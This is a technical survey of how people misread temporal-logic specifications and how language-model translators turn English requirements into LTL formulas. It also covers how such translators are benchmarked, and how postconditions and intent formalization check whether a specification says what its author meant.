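Participants correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

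Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they had found one winning plan, instead of looking for a losing one. The researchers also reanalysed the trace judgements from the 2022 LTL study and found signs of a similar weakness: people had more trouble recognising traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it.

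Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations). The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident either way. Siu and colleagues don't report an average score for this group, but across all participants, familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28).

Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. However, the text only put the formula's symbols into words, which is not how a person would explain the rules.

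### Earlier studies of Z

Siu and colleagues also summarise earlier research on Z, a notation that uses set theory to specify software. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often relied on everyday shortcuts instead of logic, especially when a specification mentioned familiar things. One shortcut is matching bias, treating a case as relevant because it repeats the words of the rule. With G(c → g), a reader with this bias would check the moments when the robot is in the corridor and the moments when the cleaners are gone. The second check is useless because a violation can occur only while the cleaners are still there.

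Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read Z but not interpret it correctly.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) had more encouraging results with students on a specification course. The students were right about 89% of symbols, but recognising notation is the easiest part. They were right about 79% of logical implications and only 63% of incomplete operations.

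### Limits of the evidence

None of these experiments had a group that worked only from plain-language specifications, so they show that people misread formulas but not that the same people would have done better with English. In capture the flag, a participant given perfectly clear English rules would still have had to look for a plan that obeyed them but lost the game, so the 45% figure measures skill at planning as well as reading.

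The samples were small, and all the students in the 2022 study came from one course at one university. Most of the capture-the-flag players had not seen the notation before the experiment. The LTL participants answered abstract questions without the software that engineers use to test formulas, which might have caught some of their errors. Greenman and colleagues point out that such software misses an error when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

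The studies were probably easier than real work in other ways too. The LTL questions involved three lights and about a line of logic. The capture-the-flag specifications had at most 49 symbols, far fewer than most mobile robots would need. The results are enough to reject the claim that formal specifications are clear to people in general, and cast doubt on it even for trained readers.

### Tutors, games and pictures

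If misconceptions are few and predictable, teaching might remove them. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website with multiple-choice questions. In one question, the learner picks the formula that requires the headlight to be on, then or later, every time the engine is on. The answer is G(e → F h). Each wrong option matches a known misconception; e → F h, for example, lacks the G. After a wrong choice, the learner sees an example of why it is wrong. After five wrong choices, the tutor explains the misconception that best fits the errors, and it adapts later questions to them.

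By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The paper reports no test before and after using the tutor, so this error rate is weak evidence about learning. Putting formulas into readable English is also hard. The tutor handles common formula shapes well, but it translates F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

In the game *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), the player is a magician whose spells work only when certain temporal formulas are true of the trace so far, so winning depends on reading the formulas correctly.

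Teaching has had modest results so far. The embedded-systems students still got 63% of their formulas wrong after the lecture, though the questions were harder. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tried to improve people's checking of STL specifications with active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work through the material themselves, but checking remained difficult (*STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, 2024).

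Other tools show what a formula means instead of teaching the notation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) recommends ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline for people who can't read logic. STL Debugger generates example signals for a formula so that its author can see where it differs from what they meant and revise it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which used STL Debugger to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations, reports that it helped even authors with a background in logic, though this evidence comes from satisfied users rather than a controlled test.

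### Better operators and ready-made patterns

Designers can also change a formal language to suit its users. Greenman and colleagues suggest a version of "eventually" that commits to the first suitable moment, and an "and then" operator whose right side applies one moment later. Both would match the meanings people tend to assume.

Replacing symbols with English words can create new errors. The 2021 students used the language Electrum, which writes the operator X as "after". Some of them wrote "Red after (not Red)", with "after" between two clauses as in English. Electrum treated the space before "after" as "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a meaning the students did not intend. The students in the next round used "next_state" instead, which seemed to help. The board that oversees Alloy, the language Electrum is based on, agreed to change the rule about spaces so that such formulas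 produce an error.

Specification patterns let people specify properties without writing formulas themselves. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published the best-known collection in 1999, after studying specifications from industry and research. A user picks a description such as "S precedes P", chooses where in the run it should apply, and copies the matching formula. Menghi and colleagues compiled a similar collection for robot missions. Patterns prevent many mistakes with the operators G, F and U, and they may also be easier to read. In controlled experiments, Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun found that people understood properties written as patterns better than properties written in LTL.

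The user still has to pick the right pattern, and an English label can leave out an important distinction. The catalogues differ on weak and strong until, so "detour" can have different meanings in two patterns with similar descriptions.

### Approving a formula

Given these results, people have little reason to trust their impression that a formula looks right. In a made-up example, suppose 70% of the formulas a reviewer sees are correct, and the reviewer approves 80% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. Approval then raises the chance that a formula is correct only from 70% to 74%.

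A better check is to have people judge single traces, the task they found easiest. The person who sent the parcel robot would probably say yes if asked whether ¬c U g is what they meant. It is more useful to ask them whether the robot has done its job if the cleaners never leave and it takes the parcel round the outside. If they say yes, the formula is wrong, and they have found this out without having to read it. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of asking them to approve one.

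*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further by having a program work out the formula from a person's answers. The person only labels traces as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language. The method has not yet been studied with human users, who will sometimes label a trace wrongly. The choice of traces also matters. All three versions of the corridor clause accept the run "cleaners leave", so approving that run would not help a person tell which version they had.

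## Translating plain language into temporal logic with language models

People get many temporal formulas wrong, so researchers have built many translators that use a language model to turn English into formulas. Reported accuracy is above 99% for some of them, but it falls sharply when the sentences or the setting are new to the translator, and some tests leave out the hardest part of the translation.

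### Lifting, translating and grounding

Most recent translators divide the job into steps. The parcel instruction shows how they work:

> Take the parcel from the dock to the lab, and stay out of the corridor until the cleaners have left.

Lifting finds the phrases that name conditions and replaces each with a symbol. Here the conditions are picking up the parcel at the dock (A), delivering it in the lab (B), being in the corridor (C) and the cleaners having left (D). What remains is a sentence pattern:

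> Do A, then B, and stay out of C until D.

The translator turns this pattern into F(A ∧ F B) ∧ (¬C U D). An instruction to carry a tray from the kitchen to the hall, avoiding the stage until the play ends, has the same pattern, so a model that has learned the pattern once can use it for both instructions.

Grounding then matches each symbol to a proposition the robot can detect. A becomes p, B becomes l, C becomes c and D becomes g, which gives the familiar formula F(p ∧ F l) ∧ (¬c U g). The labelling function still has to determine when each proposition is true.

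A mistake at any step can change what the robot does:

| Step | Mistake | Resulting formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | "Stay out of the corridor" becomes a single symbol, and grounding matches it to c | c U g | The robot has to wait in the corridor, among the cleaners |
| Translation | The condition points the wrong way | G(g → c) instead of G(c → g) | The robot may drive among the cleaners, and must be in the corridor once they have gone |
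| Grounding | "The lab" becomes a different lab, m | F(p ∧ F m) | The robot delivers the parcel to the wrong room |

All of these formulas are valid LTL, so none would trigger an error message.

A translation can also drop a condition altogether. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (William English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) introduces the task with the sentence "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room," which it translates as F(red_room ∧ F green_room). A robot that goes to the red room and then to the green room without moving the box satisfies this formula, unless green_room is defined to mean that the box is there.

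### From fixed patterns to language models

The earliest translation systems worked only with restricted English. In 2008, Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues published rules for turning structured English sentences into robot controllers. A year later, Allen Nikora and Galen Balcom trained classifiers to recognise which of Dwyer's specification patterns a requirement matched, but left generating the formula to future work. NASA's FRET tool translates requirements written in its own restricted English into temporal logic.

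Neural networks trained on sentences paired with formulas came next. They accepted freer wording but needed many such pairs, which are scarce because experts have to write the formulas. Three systems from 2023 used large language models to address this shortage.

nl2spec, by Matthias Cosler and colleagues, asks a language model for a formula and for a list showing which part of the sentence became which part of the formula. The user can correct one entry in the list and have the model try again. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, reproduce its results on 36 hard sentences. With OpenAI's model Codex, nl2spec got 44.4% right at the first attempt and 86.1% after users' corrections.

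NL2TL, by Yongchao Chen and colleagues, made lifting a separate step. A GPT model replaces the conditions with symbols, and T5, a much smaller model trained only on lifted sentences, writes the formula. Lang2LTL, by Jason Xinyu Liu and colleagues, focused on grounding. It matches phrases about places to landmarks on a map, so a robot can follow instructions in a city that was not in the training data.

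### How researchers score translations

The simplest score is exact match, which compares the text of the translator's formula with that of a reference formula. It is too strict because it counts ¬F c as an error when the reference is G ¬c, although both formulas forbid the corridor at every moment.

Most recent studies test whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. A program such as Spot turns both formulas into automata and searches for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the translation counts as correct. This test is exact, but the reference itself may not express what the speaker meant.

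Researchers can also judge a translator's formula on example traces. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, that pairs each sentence with one trace that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. A formula passes if it accepts the first and rejects the second. The violating trace is needed because a formula that is true of every trace would otherwise pass.

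Two traces still leave a lot untested. If the good trace for the parcel sentence were "cleaners leave" and the bad one "shortcut", strong until and weak until would both pass, although they give different results on "detour".

VLTL-Bench has three invented settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. When English and colleagues supplied correctly lifted sentences, NL2TL's translation model got 100% right in all three. When the system also had to lift and ground the sentences, using small GPT models from 2025 or earlier, its score fell to 46% in the warehouse, 54% in search and rescue and 60% with the traffic lights.

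Even those lower figures may be too high. In the warehouse, the best grounding method got every proposition in a sentence right only 13% of the time, so it is hard to see how 46% of the complete formulas could be correct. For the traffic lights, the figures are 51% for grounding and 60% for complete formulas. The end-to-end scores are almost identical to the scores on the two traces, so they probably include formulas with a wrong proposition that did not show up on either trace.

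The wording makes grounding harder than it would be in a real warehouse. One sentence uses "long chair" for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass. But real users also have their own names for things, and a test that supplies the symbols doesn't measure whether the translator can handle those names.

### Restricting what the translator can write

A language model writes a formula one token at a time, and at each step most of the tokens in its vocabulary would be invalid. After "c U", for example, the next symbol can't be a closing bracket or another U. GraFT, the translator in *Grammar-Forced Translation*, uses the grammar of temporal logic to set the probability of every invalid token to zero. This leaves 1 to 20 choices at each step instead of 32,182.

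The grammar guarantees that the formula is well-formed, but not that its meaning is correct. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the right token, 0.1 to other valid tokens and 0.5 to invalid ones. Removing the invalid tokens raises the right token's probability to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But if the model had given 0.4 to a wrong valid token and 0.1 to the right one, the wrong token's probability would rise to 0.8 instead.

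GraFT applies the same restriction during training, so the model is trained to pick the right token from only the valid ones. English and colleagues prove that this never increases the training loss, which is higher when the model gives the right token less probability. The restriction redistributes the invalid tokens' probability among the valid ones, including the right one, so a lower loss is no evidence of better translation.

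GraFT also changes the lifting step. A GPT model asked to rewrite a sentence with symbols may also reword the rest of it, and in one case it dropped the word "eventually". GraFT prevents such deletions by using BERT, a smaller model, only to number the tokens of the original sentence. A token gets 0 if it belongs to no condition, 1 if it belongs to the first condition, and so on. BERT can still mislabel a word.

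English and colleagues tested GraFT on 1,000 sentences from each of three collections of robot commands. The table gives the percentage of correct translations after training on 2,000 examples from all three collections, and after training that left out the collection being tested. In the tests after training on all three, NL2TL used GPT-4o-mini for lifting.

| Collection | NL2TL, all three | GraFT, all three | NL2TL, left out | GraFT, left out |
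|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup World | 98.2 | 99.9 | 60.2 | 63.2 |
| GLTL | 97.4 | 99.8 | 23.1 | 41.1 |
| Navigation | 86.7 | 99.1 | 14.6 | 21.2 |

The paper reports an average gain of 14.06 percentage points outside the training domain, but six of the nine results in that average are for collections that were in the training data. On the collections left out of training, the average gain is 9.2 points.

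The scores near 100% are less surprising given how few formulas the collections contain. Cleanup World has 2,130 different sentences but only 39 different formulas, or about 55 sentences per formula, so a model can do well by learning to recognise 39 patterns.

Andresel and colleagues measured how much a grammar helps on its own. LTLGuard, their system for companies that don't want to send confidential requirements to an outside service, uses models small enough to run locally. They tested it on 70 requirements. The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the four models.

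| Set-up | Valid formulas (%) | Correct meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95.7 | 68.5 |
| Grammar in the prompt and enforced | 97.1 | 50.0 |
| The same, plus similar examples | 95.7 | 75.7 |
| Grammar enforced but not in the prompt, plus similar examples and error messages | 97.1 | 78.6 |

With the grammar, slightly more formulas were valid but far fewer were correct. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which LTLGuard finds by searching a store of lifted sentences for the ones closest to the new sentence. The benefit was larger for weaker models. Mistral-7B went from 7.1% correct on its own to 40.0% with the best set-up.

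### Choosing answers instead of generating text

Schön and colleagues go further and replace text generation with a classifier. It has 421 million parameters, and they designed it for robots with little battery power and no internet connection. In one pass, it picks answers to a fixed list of questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must visit somewhere, which place comes first, and whether the robot must avoid a place until something happens. Each pattern of instruction has a ready-made formula, and a simple program fills in the answers.

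A fixed list can't cover every way of nesting one pattern inside another, so a second version builds the formula from the outside in, choosing a symbol for each open position. For the parcel sentence, it would choose ∧ first, then F and U, then ∧, ¬ and g, then p, F and c, and finally l. That takes five passes, one for each level of the formula.

The table compares these classifiers with the best of five language models that Schön and colleagues trained on the same data, and with single runs of two large commercial models. Each figure is the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference.

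| Test set | Classifier | Best local language model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a delivery robot | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| 1,992 sentences with formula shapes not seen in training | 66.3 | 52.2 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 95.4 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 96.2 |

On a laptop, the one-pass classifier took 0.055 seconds and used 0.84 joules per robot instruction, while the local language model took 0.26 seconds and used 5.56 joules. The version for nested formulas doesn't have this advantage. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it took 7.5 seconds per sentence, while the language model took 1.9 seconds.

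New formula shapes were the hardest test even for the large models. The classifier scored 44.1% on them when trained on the original sentences alone. Adding thousands of generated sentences with other shapes raised this to 66.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from variety in the training data.

Schön and colleagues point out that when a translator picks formulas from a list, its accuracy can't exceed the share of intended formulas that the list can express. For the delivery robot, that share was 674 out of 678. For the rover it was 100% by design, because the eleven families of patterns that define the questions also produced the test commands. This overlap probably helps explain the high scores in the last row. The list also has no weak until, so a parcel robot using it would count the detour as a failure, whatever the user meant.

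### Translators that can ask for help

The classifier returns a formula for every sentence, even when its confidence is low. ConformalNL2LTL, which Jun Wang, David Smith Sundarsingh and colleagues presented in 2025, can instead request help from a person. It builds a formula piece by piece, with a language model answering a question at each step. According to English and colleagues, the system keeps a piece if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise requests help.

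The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any model. In the basic form of the method, a developer collects sentences with known formulas and records the model's confidence in each right answer. Suppose there are 99 sentences and the user will tolerate a 5% error rate. The developer takes the fifth-lowest of the 99 confidence values, say 0.30. For a new sentence, the translator keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.30.

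The answers the translator keeps include the right one at least 95% of the time. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the other 99, the confidence value of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. The translator discards the right answer only if that value is among the lowest five, which happens 5% of the time.

If only one answer remains, the translator uses it. If strong until has a confidence of 0.5 and weak until has 0.4, both remain, and the translator prompts the user to say what the robot should do if the cleaners never leave.

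Producing a formula takes several steps, so a 5% error limit on each step would not keep the error rate for the whole formula to 5%. If each of five steps is independently correct 95% of the time, all five are correct only 77% of the time. The developer can avoid this by recording the least certain step of each whole formula.

The guarantee holds only for sentences like those used to set the threshold, so it no longer applies if the robot moves from an office to a mine. The answers treated as correct are also just the ones someone wrote for the 99 sentences. If that person always used strong until, the translator may learn to use it with full confidence and never ask for clarification.

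### Checking formulas with logic

Once a translator has written formulas, other programs can reason about them. LTLGuard gives all the formulas for a system to a solver, which checks whether any trace could satisfy them together. Andresel and colleagues tried it on these requirements:

- Every request must be granted.
- Requests will not be granted.
- Some request will be made.

The translator produced

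G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

and the solver correctly reported a conflict. Without the last requirement there would be none, because a system that never receives a request satisfies the other two.

Rewording the second requirement gave worse results. The translator turned "no request shall be granted" into G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The solver still correctly reported a conflict, but attributed it to the wrong cause, a contradiction between this formula and F request. With "requests are never granted", the most accurate set-up joined the requirements with "or" instead of "and". A single trace then has to satisfy only one of them, so the conflict disappears.

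Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, use logic to compare several translations of the same sentence. Their system works with finite traces and repeats a cycle:

1. Four generators, made from two language models at two settings each, write a formula.
2. A program turns the formulas into automata and finds traces on which they disagree.
3. A language model reads each trace and judges whether the sentence allows it.
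4. The generators receive these judgements, with reasons, and revise their formulas.

If one generator translated the corridor clause with weak until and the others used strong until, the program would find a trace like "detour", which only the weak version accepts. The judge would then have to decide whether a robot that goes round the outside has followed the instruction. This is easier than deciding how to write "until" in logic, just as people find single traces easier to judge than formulas.

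The cycle ends when all the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most central of them is close to another. If all four generators make the same mistake at the start, there is no disagreement to examine and the mistake stays. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because they found that the generators were all correct much more often than they were all wrong. The judge was also one of the two models that wrote the formulas, so it may repeat its own misreading when it judges a trace.

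### Ambiguous sentences with one right answer

Before testing their system, Saha and colleagues checked four existing test sets. In one of them, 76 of the 100 test sentences also appeared in the training data. In two others, 60 of 193 sentences were ambiguous about order. An example is "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 stand for places. The reference formula lets the robot visit AP2 before it has been to AP1. Saha and colleagues think it shouldn't. They appeal to Grice's principle that speakers say no more than they need to, so the word "first" must be there for a reason. Their reading is plausible, but people also say "first" just to begin a list, so the principle can't establish that one formula is right for every speaker.

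They tested the translators with and without the ambiguous sentences. The comparison included AdaRule, which learns translation rules from the training data, and ordinary prompting with five examples, using the same models as NeuroSTAR. For the robot instructions, they also reworded seven sentences in which "there" could refer to more than one place.

| Test set | AdaRule | Prompting | NeuroSTAR |
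|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 77.6 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Robot instructions, without ambiguous ones | 88.1 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| Synthetic sentences | 78.9 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Synthetic sentences, without ambiguous ones | 81.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |

Removing the ambiguous synthetic sentences raised the score for ordinary prompting by 21 points. Most of its apparent errors on the synthetic set were in sentences with two reasonable readings, where its translation used a different reading from the reference. AdaRule was ahead on the full synthetic set, probably because it had learned from its training data which reading the references used.

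NeuroSTAR's headline gain of 8 to 18 points is its lead over AdaRule on the unambiguous sentences. Its lead over ordinary prompting is much smaller, from −0.7 to 5.4 points across all the test sets. The set with the duplicates had at most 24 test sentences left, so the 4.4-point lead there amounts to about one sentence. Automata may be worth using on harder texts, but these benchmarks give little evidence of that.

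The robot instructions in this table come from the same collection as the 678 that Schön and colleagues used. Disagreement about the word "first" may therefore also explain some of the points the commercial models lost on that test.

LTLGuard's results show a related problem, because its store of examples contained sentences with the same structure as 15 of nl2spec's 36 hard sentences. With those examples, LTLGuard scored 75.0% on the 36 sentences, not far below the 86.1% that nl2spec reached with human help. When Andresel and colleagues removed those examples, the score fell to 50.0%. It rose to 63.9% when they also accepted other plausible readings.

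One of the 36 sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The condition could mean that neither a nor b holds, or only that they don't both hold. The model used the second reading, which matched the reference, when the store contained a near-copy of the sentence, and the first reading when it didn't. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with the near-copy, the model's answer changed to match. A company could use this to make a translator follow the company's conventions. On a benchmark, however, the score partly measures whether the convention was already in the store.

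Sometimes the reference translation is the less natural reading. One of LTLGuard's own 70 requirements is "The system shall eventually reach a safe state." The expected translation is GF safe, which requires the system to be safe again and again for ever. The model wrote F safe, as most readers probably would.

Reference formulas can also contain something that the sentence lacks. One VLTL-Bench template reads, in effect, "If A holds and B holds next, then C holds in the step after that." Its formula starts with G, which makes it apply at every moment. A model trained on the templates learns to add the G, but a model that translates the words literally leaves it out and is marked wrong. All of VLTL-Bench comes from 43 templates, so learning a few such conventions can improve a model's score a lot.

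### Real requirements and laws

Documents written for other purposes are a better test of whether translators are ready for use. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from seven software documents, with two worked examples in the prompt, and had the models choose their own propositions. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers marked all 450 formulas by hand, accepting any that captured the meaning.

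| Model | Correct at the first attempt (%) | At least one of five correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 93 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron | 69 | 93 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63 | 87 |

The second column overstates the models' ability, because someone still has to recognise the correct formula among the five. The texts alone don't explain the gap between 83% here and 97% for the mine rover. These models are older than those Schön and colleagues tested, and the rover's translators also received a fixed list of propositions. In this study, 29 formulas had a badly formed proposition, often because the model had combined several conditions into one. The most common error, in 32 formulas, was leaving out part of the requirement.

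The kind of statement affected difficulty more than its length did. Two of the 15 requirements produced about two-fifths of all the wrong formulas. Under one of them, only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. The models often translated only one of these two rules.

The other allows a manual override except under two conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

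where a means that automatic control is on and p that the override is available. This formula makes the override available when neither condition holds. It says nothing about the times when one does, so a system that always allows the override satisfies it. The requirement's whole purpose was to forbid that.

Laws are even harder to translate than robot instructions. Saha and colleagues ran NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions. The four generators' first formulas were equivalent for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the laws.

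These laws had no reference formulas, so the researchers checked each formula using a shortest trace that violated it. They asked two raters, plus a third if the two disagreed, whether the trace also broke the law. It did for 89 of the 106 formulas they checked (84%).

This check can reveal a formula that forbids something legal. It can't reveal one that permits something illegal, as Saha and colleagues' main example illustrates. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. Leaving out the exception for police directions, the formula has the form

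G(approaching → F(pulled over, and staying there until the vehicle has passed))

The researchers interpret F as "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", but F sets no deadline. A driver who ignores the siren and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula, because by then the emergency vehicle has passed. Every trace that violates the formula also breaks the law, so raters would approve any violating trace they saw.

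The most common limitation was the vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written a list of 352 propositions for these laws, including "ego_aggressive_driving", where "ego" is the car under test. Virginia's section on aggressive driving describes several offences, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR translated the whole section as G ¬ego_aggressive_driving, so whoever builds the detector for that proposition has to supply the content of the law.

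## Judging whether a formal specification says what was meant

Saha and colleagues had to ask people whether their formulas matched Virginia's driving laws. No program could make the comparison, because a law's meaning isn't written as a formula. More accurate translators won't remove this limit, which applies equally to contracts for ordinary software.

### Why no proof can show that a specification is faithful

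A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly what its author meant to accept. There is a short argument that nobody can prove this:

1. A proof relates one formal text to another.
2. What a person wants is not a formal text.
3. So no proof can show that a specification is faithful.

The first premise holds because each step of a proof applies a fixed rule to formal text, so anything used in a proof must first be put in formal terms. A verifier can prove that a sorting program meets a contract, but it can't take "put these in order" as input. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow in which language models translate the program, its documentation and the property the developer cares about. The paper warns against treating the result as end-to-end verification, because formal guarantees don't cover all of those translations.

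The second premise has near-exceptions. If someone wants a faster program with the same outputs, the old program is already a formal statement of nearly everything they want. A proof that the two programs are equivalent would mostly settle whether the new one is what they wanted. The port of Bun came close to this case, except that Sumner didn't want to keep the old program's faults.

A proof can still show that a specification is wrong when combined with a single human judgement. If the person who sent the parcel robot says that the detour is acceptable, a program can prove that ¬c U g rejects it, which shows that the formula is unfaithful. But no number of such judgements can prove a formula right while some behaviours remain unjudged.

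### People who find out what they want along the way

People often don't have a complete intent before anyone writes it down, though the argument seems to assume they do. Some preferences are latent, and Brooker describes specification as a conversation of "yes, and" and "no, but" in which the person's wishes develop. If the person's answers create the intent, a program could record those answers and prove that the specification agrees with all of them.

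A proof can show that a formal specification agrees with a person's recorded answers about example cases, but it doesn't cover cases the person hasn't judged. A person can judge every case only when there are few of them. People also give wrong answers and change their minds.

The objection changes what faithfulness means. A specification can't match an idea that nobody has formed yet, so the test has to be whether the person would still endorse it after seeing what it accepts and rejects. That is harder to check than a match with a fixed idea, because the person's view can shift during the checking. That possibility is also a good reason to show people examples early, while the specification is still easy to change.

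### From tests to domain-specific languages

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. He distinguishes it from translating a complete text into logic, because a request to a coding agent is usually incomplete to begin with. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, arranges the possible specifications in four levels:

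| Level | Example | What the computer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the output is [1,3,4] | runs the program on that input |
| Code contracts | Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input | checks the condition whenever the program runs |
| Logical contracts | The same condition, for every possible list | proves it without running the program |
| Domain-specific languages | The exact layout of a network message | generates the program from it |

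The condition in the second and third rows is a postcondition, a statement that must be true when part of a program finishes. Programmers can write code contracts in ordinary languages such as Python or Java, but logical contracts need a language with a verifier, such as Dafny or Verus.

Lahiri's example at the last level is 3DGen, in which language models translate prose standards for network messages into a small language called 3D. A compiler then generates a program that reads the messages and provably matches the 3D text. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 standard formats. Lahiri calls specifications at this level complete, which they are in the sense that they determine what the program does. However, the proof shows only that the program matches the 3D text, not that the model read the standard correctly.

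*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on Imperial College London's website, recommends property-based testing as a step between tests and contracts. A tool runs the program on thousands of random inputs and checks a general property each time. For a sorting function, the essay's example property is that no number in the output is larger than the next one. Checking this catches many mistakes that a few hand-picked tests would miss, but a function that always returns an empty list would also pass the check.

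The essay also warns that a full formal specification of a real application is often much harder and longer to write than the application itself. This supports Lahiri's advice to start with a few tests at the points where models are likely to interpret a request differently, and to add stronger specifications only where reliability requires them.

### Which duplicates to remove

Lahiri's main example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. The other removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a language model typically writes a program for the first reading. A user who wants the second could specify it with two lines of Python:

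`all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`

`all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. It rejects [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. The second line requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result.

Lahiri judges such a postcondition by two properties. A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. A faithful specification is both. Nobody can check these properties directly against the user's intent, so Lahiri measures them with tests whose expected outputs the user accepts. The specification should accept each expected output and reject altered versions of it. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

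The table applies this method to three versions of the postcondition. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) used the same example with only the first line. The third version adds a line that forbids repeats in the result.

| Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | First line only | Both lines | With no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
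| [1,3,4], as intended | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [1,2,3,4] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,3] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,1,3,4] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness score | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

All three versions are sound on this test. The first accepts an empty list because a statement about every number in the result is true when the result has no numbers. Lahiri's two lines reject the empty list but still accept [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate even though the task is to remove duplicates.

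The score depends on which altered outputs someone thinks of trying. All three versions also accept [4,3,1], which has the right numbers in a different order. If the user cares about the order, the third version is incomplete. If the order doesn't matter, [4,3,1] is a correct output, and a specification that rejected it would be unsound. A score below 100% can therefore come from either a gap in the specification or freedom the user wanted to leave.

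The specification could remove all doubt by requiring the result to equal the list of numbers that occur once, in their original order. Written in Python, that requirement is already a one-line program for the task.

### The empty list of common elements

Experts can miss the same kind of gap. In an example that Lahiri takes from an earlier study, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny contract for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The contract has two clauses:

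- If x is in the result, x is in both lists.
- The result contains no repeats.

Expert reviewers had labelled this contract "strong". It is sound, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, just as a robot that never picks up the parcel satisfies "whenever you pick up the parcel, deliver it". For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the expected output is [2,3], but a program that tests altered outputs will show that the contract also accepts [ ]. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first clause fixes this by requiring the result to include every shared element.

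Across all the specifications, this kind of automatic check found three wrong labels and two specifications that were inconsistent because of copying errors. The human reviewers had missed all five.

### Postconditions and real bugs

Endres and colleagues tested whether generated postconditions are useful on real software. They used Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects that includes the faulty and repaired versions of each program. GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, wrote ten postconditions for each faulty method from the comments describing it. In one setting, the models also received the faulty code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the repaired program satisfied it in every test and the faulty program violated it in at least one.

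In one case, a comment gave the maximum number of characters per line of text, but the program sometimes produced longer lines. GPT-4 turned the comment into a check on the length of every line, which exposed the fault.

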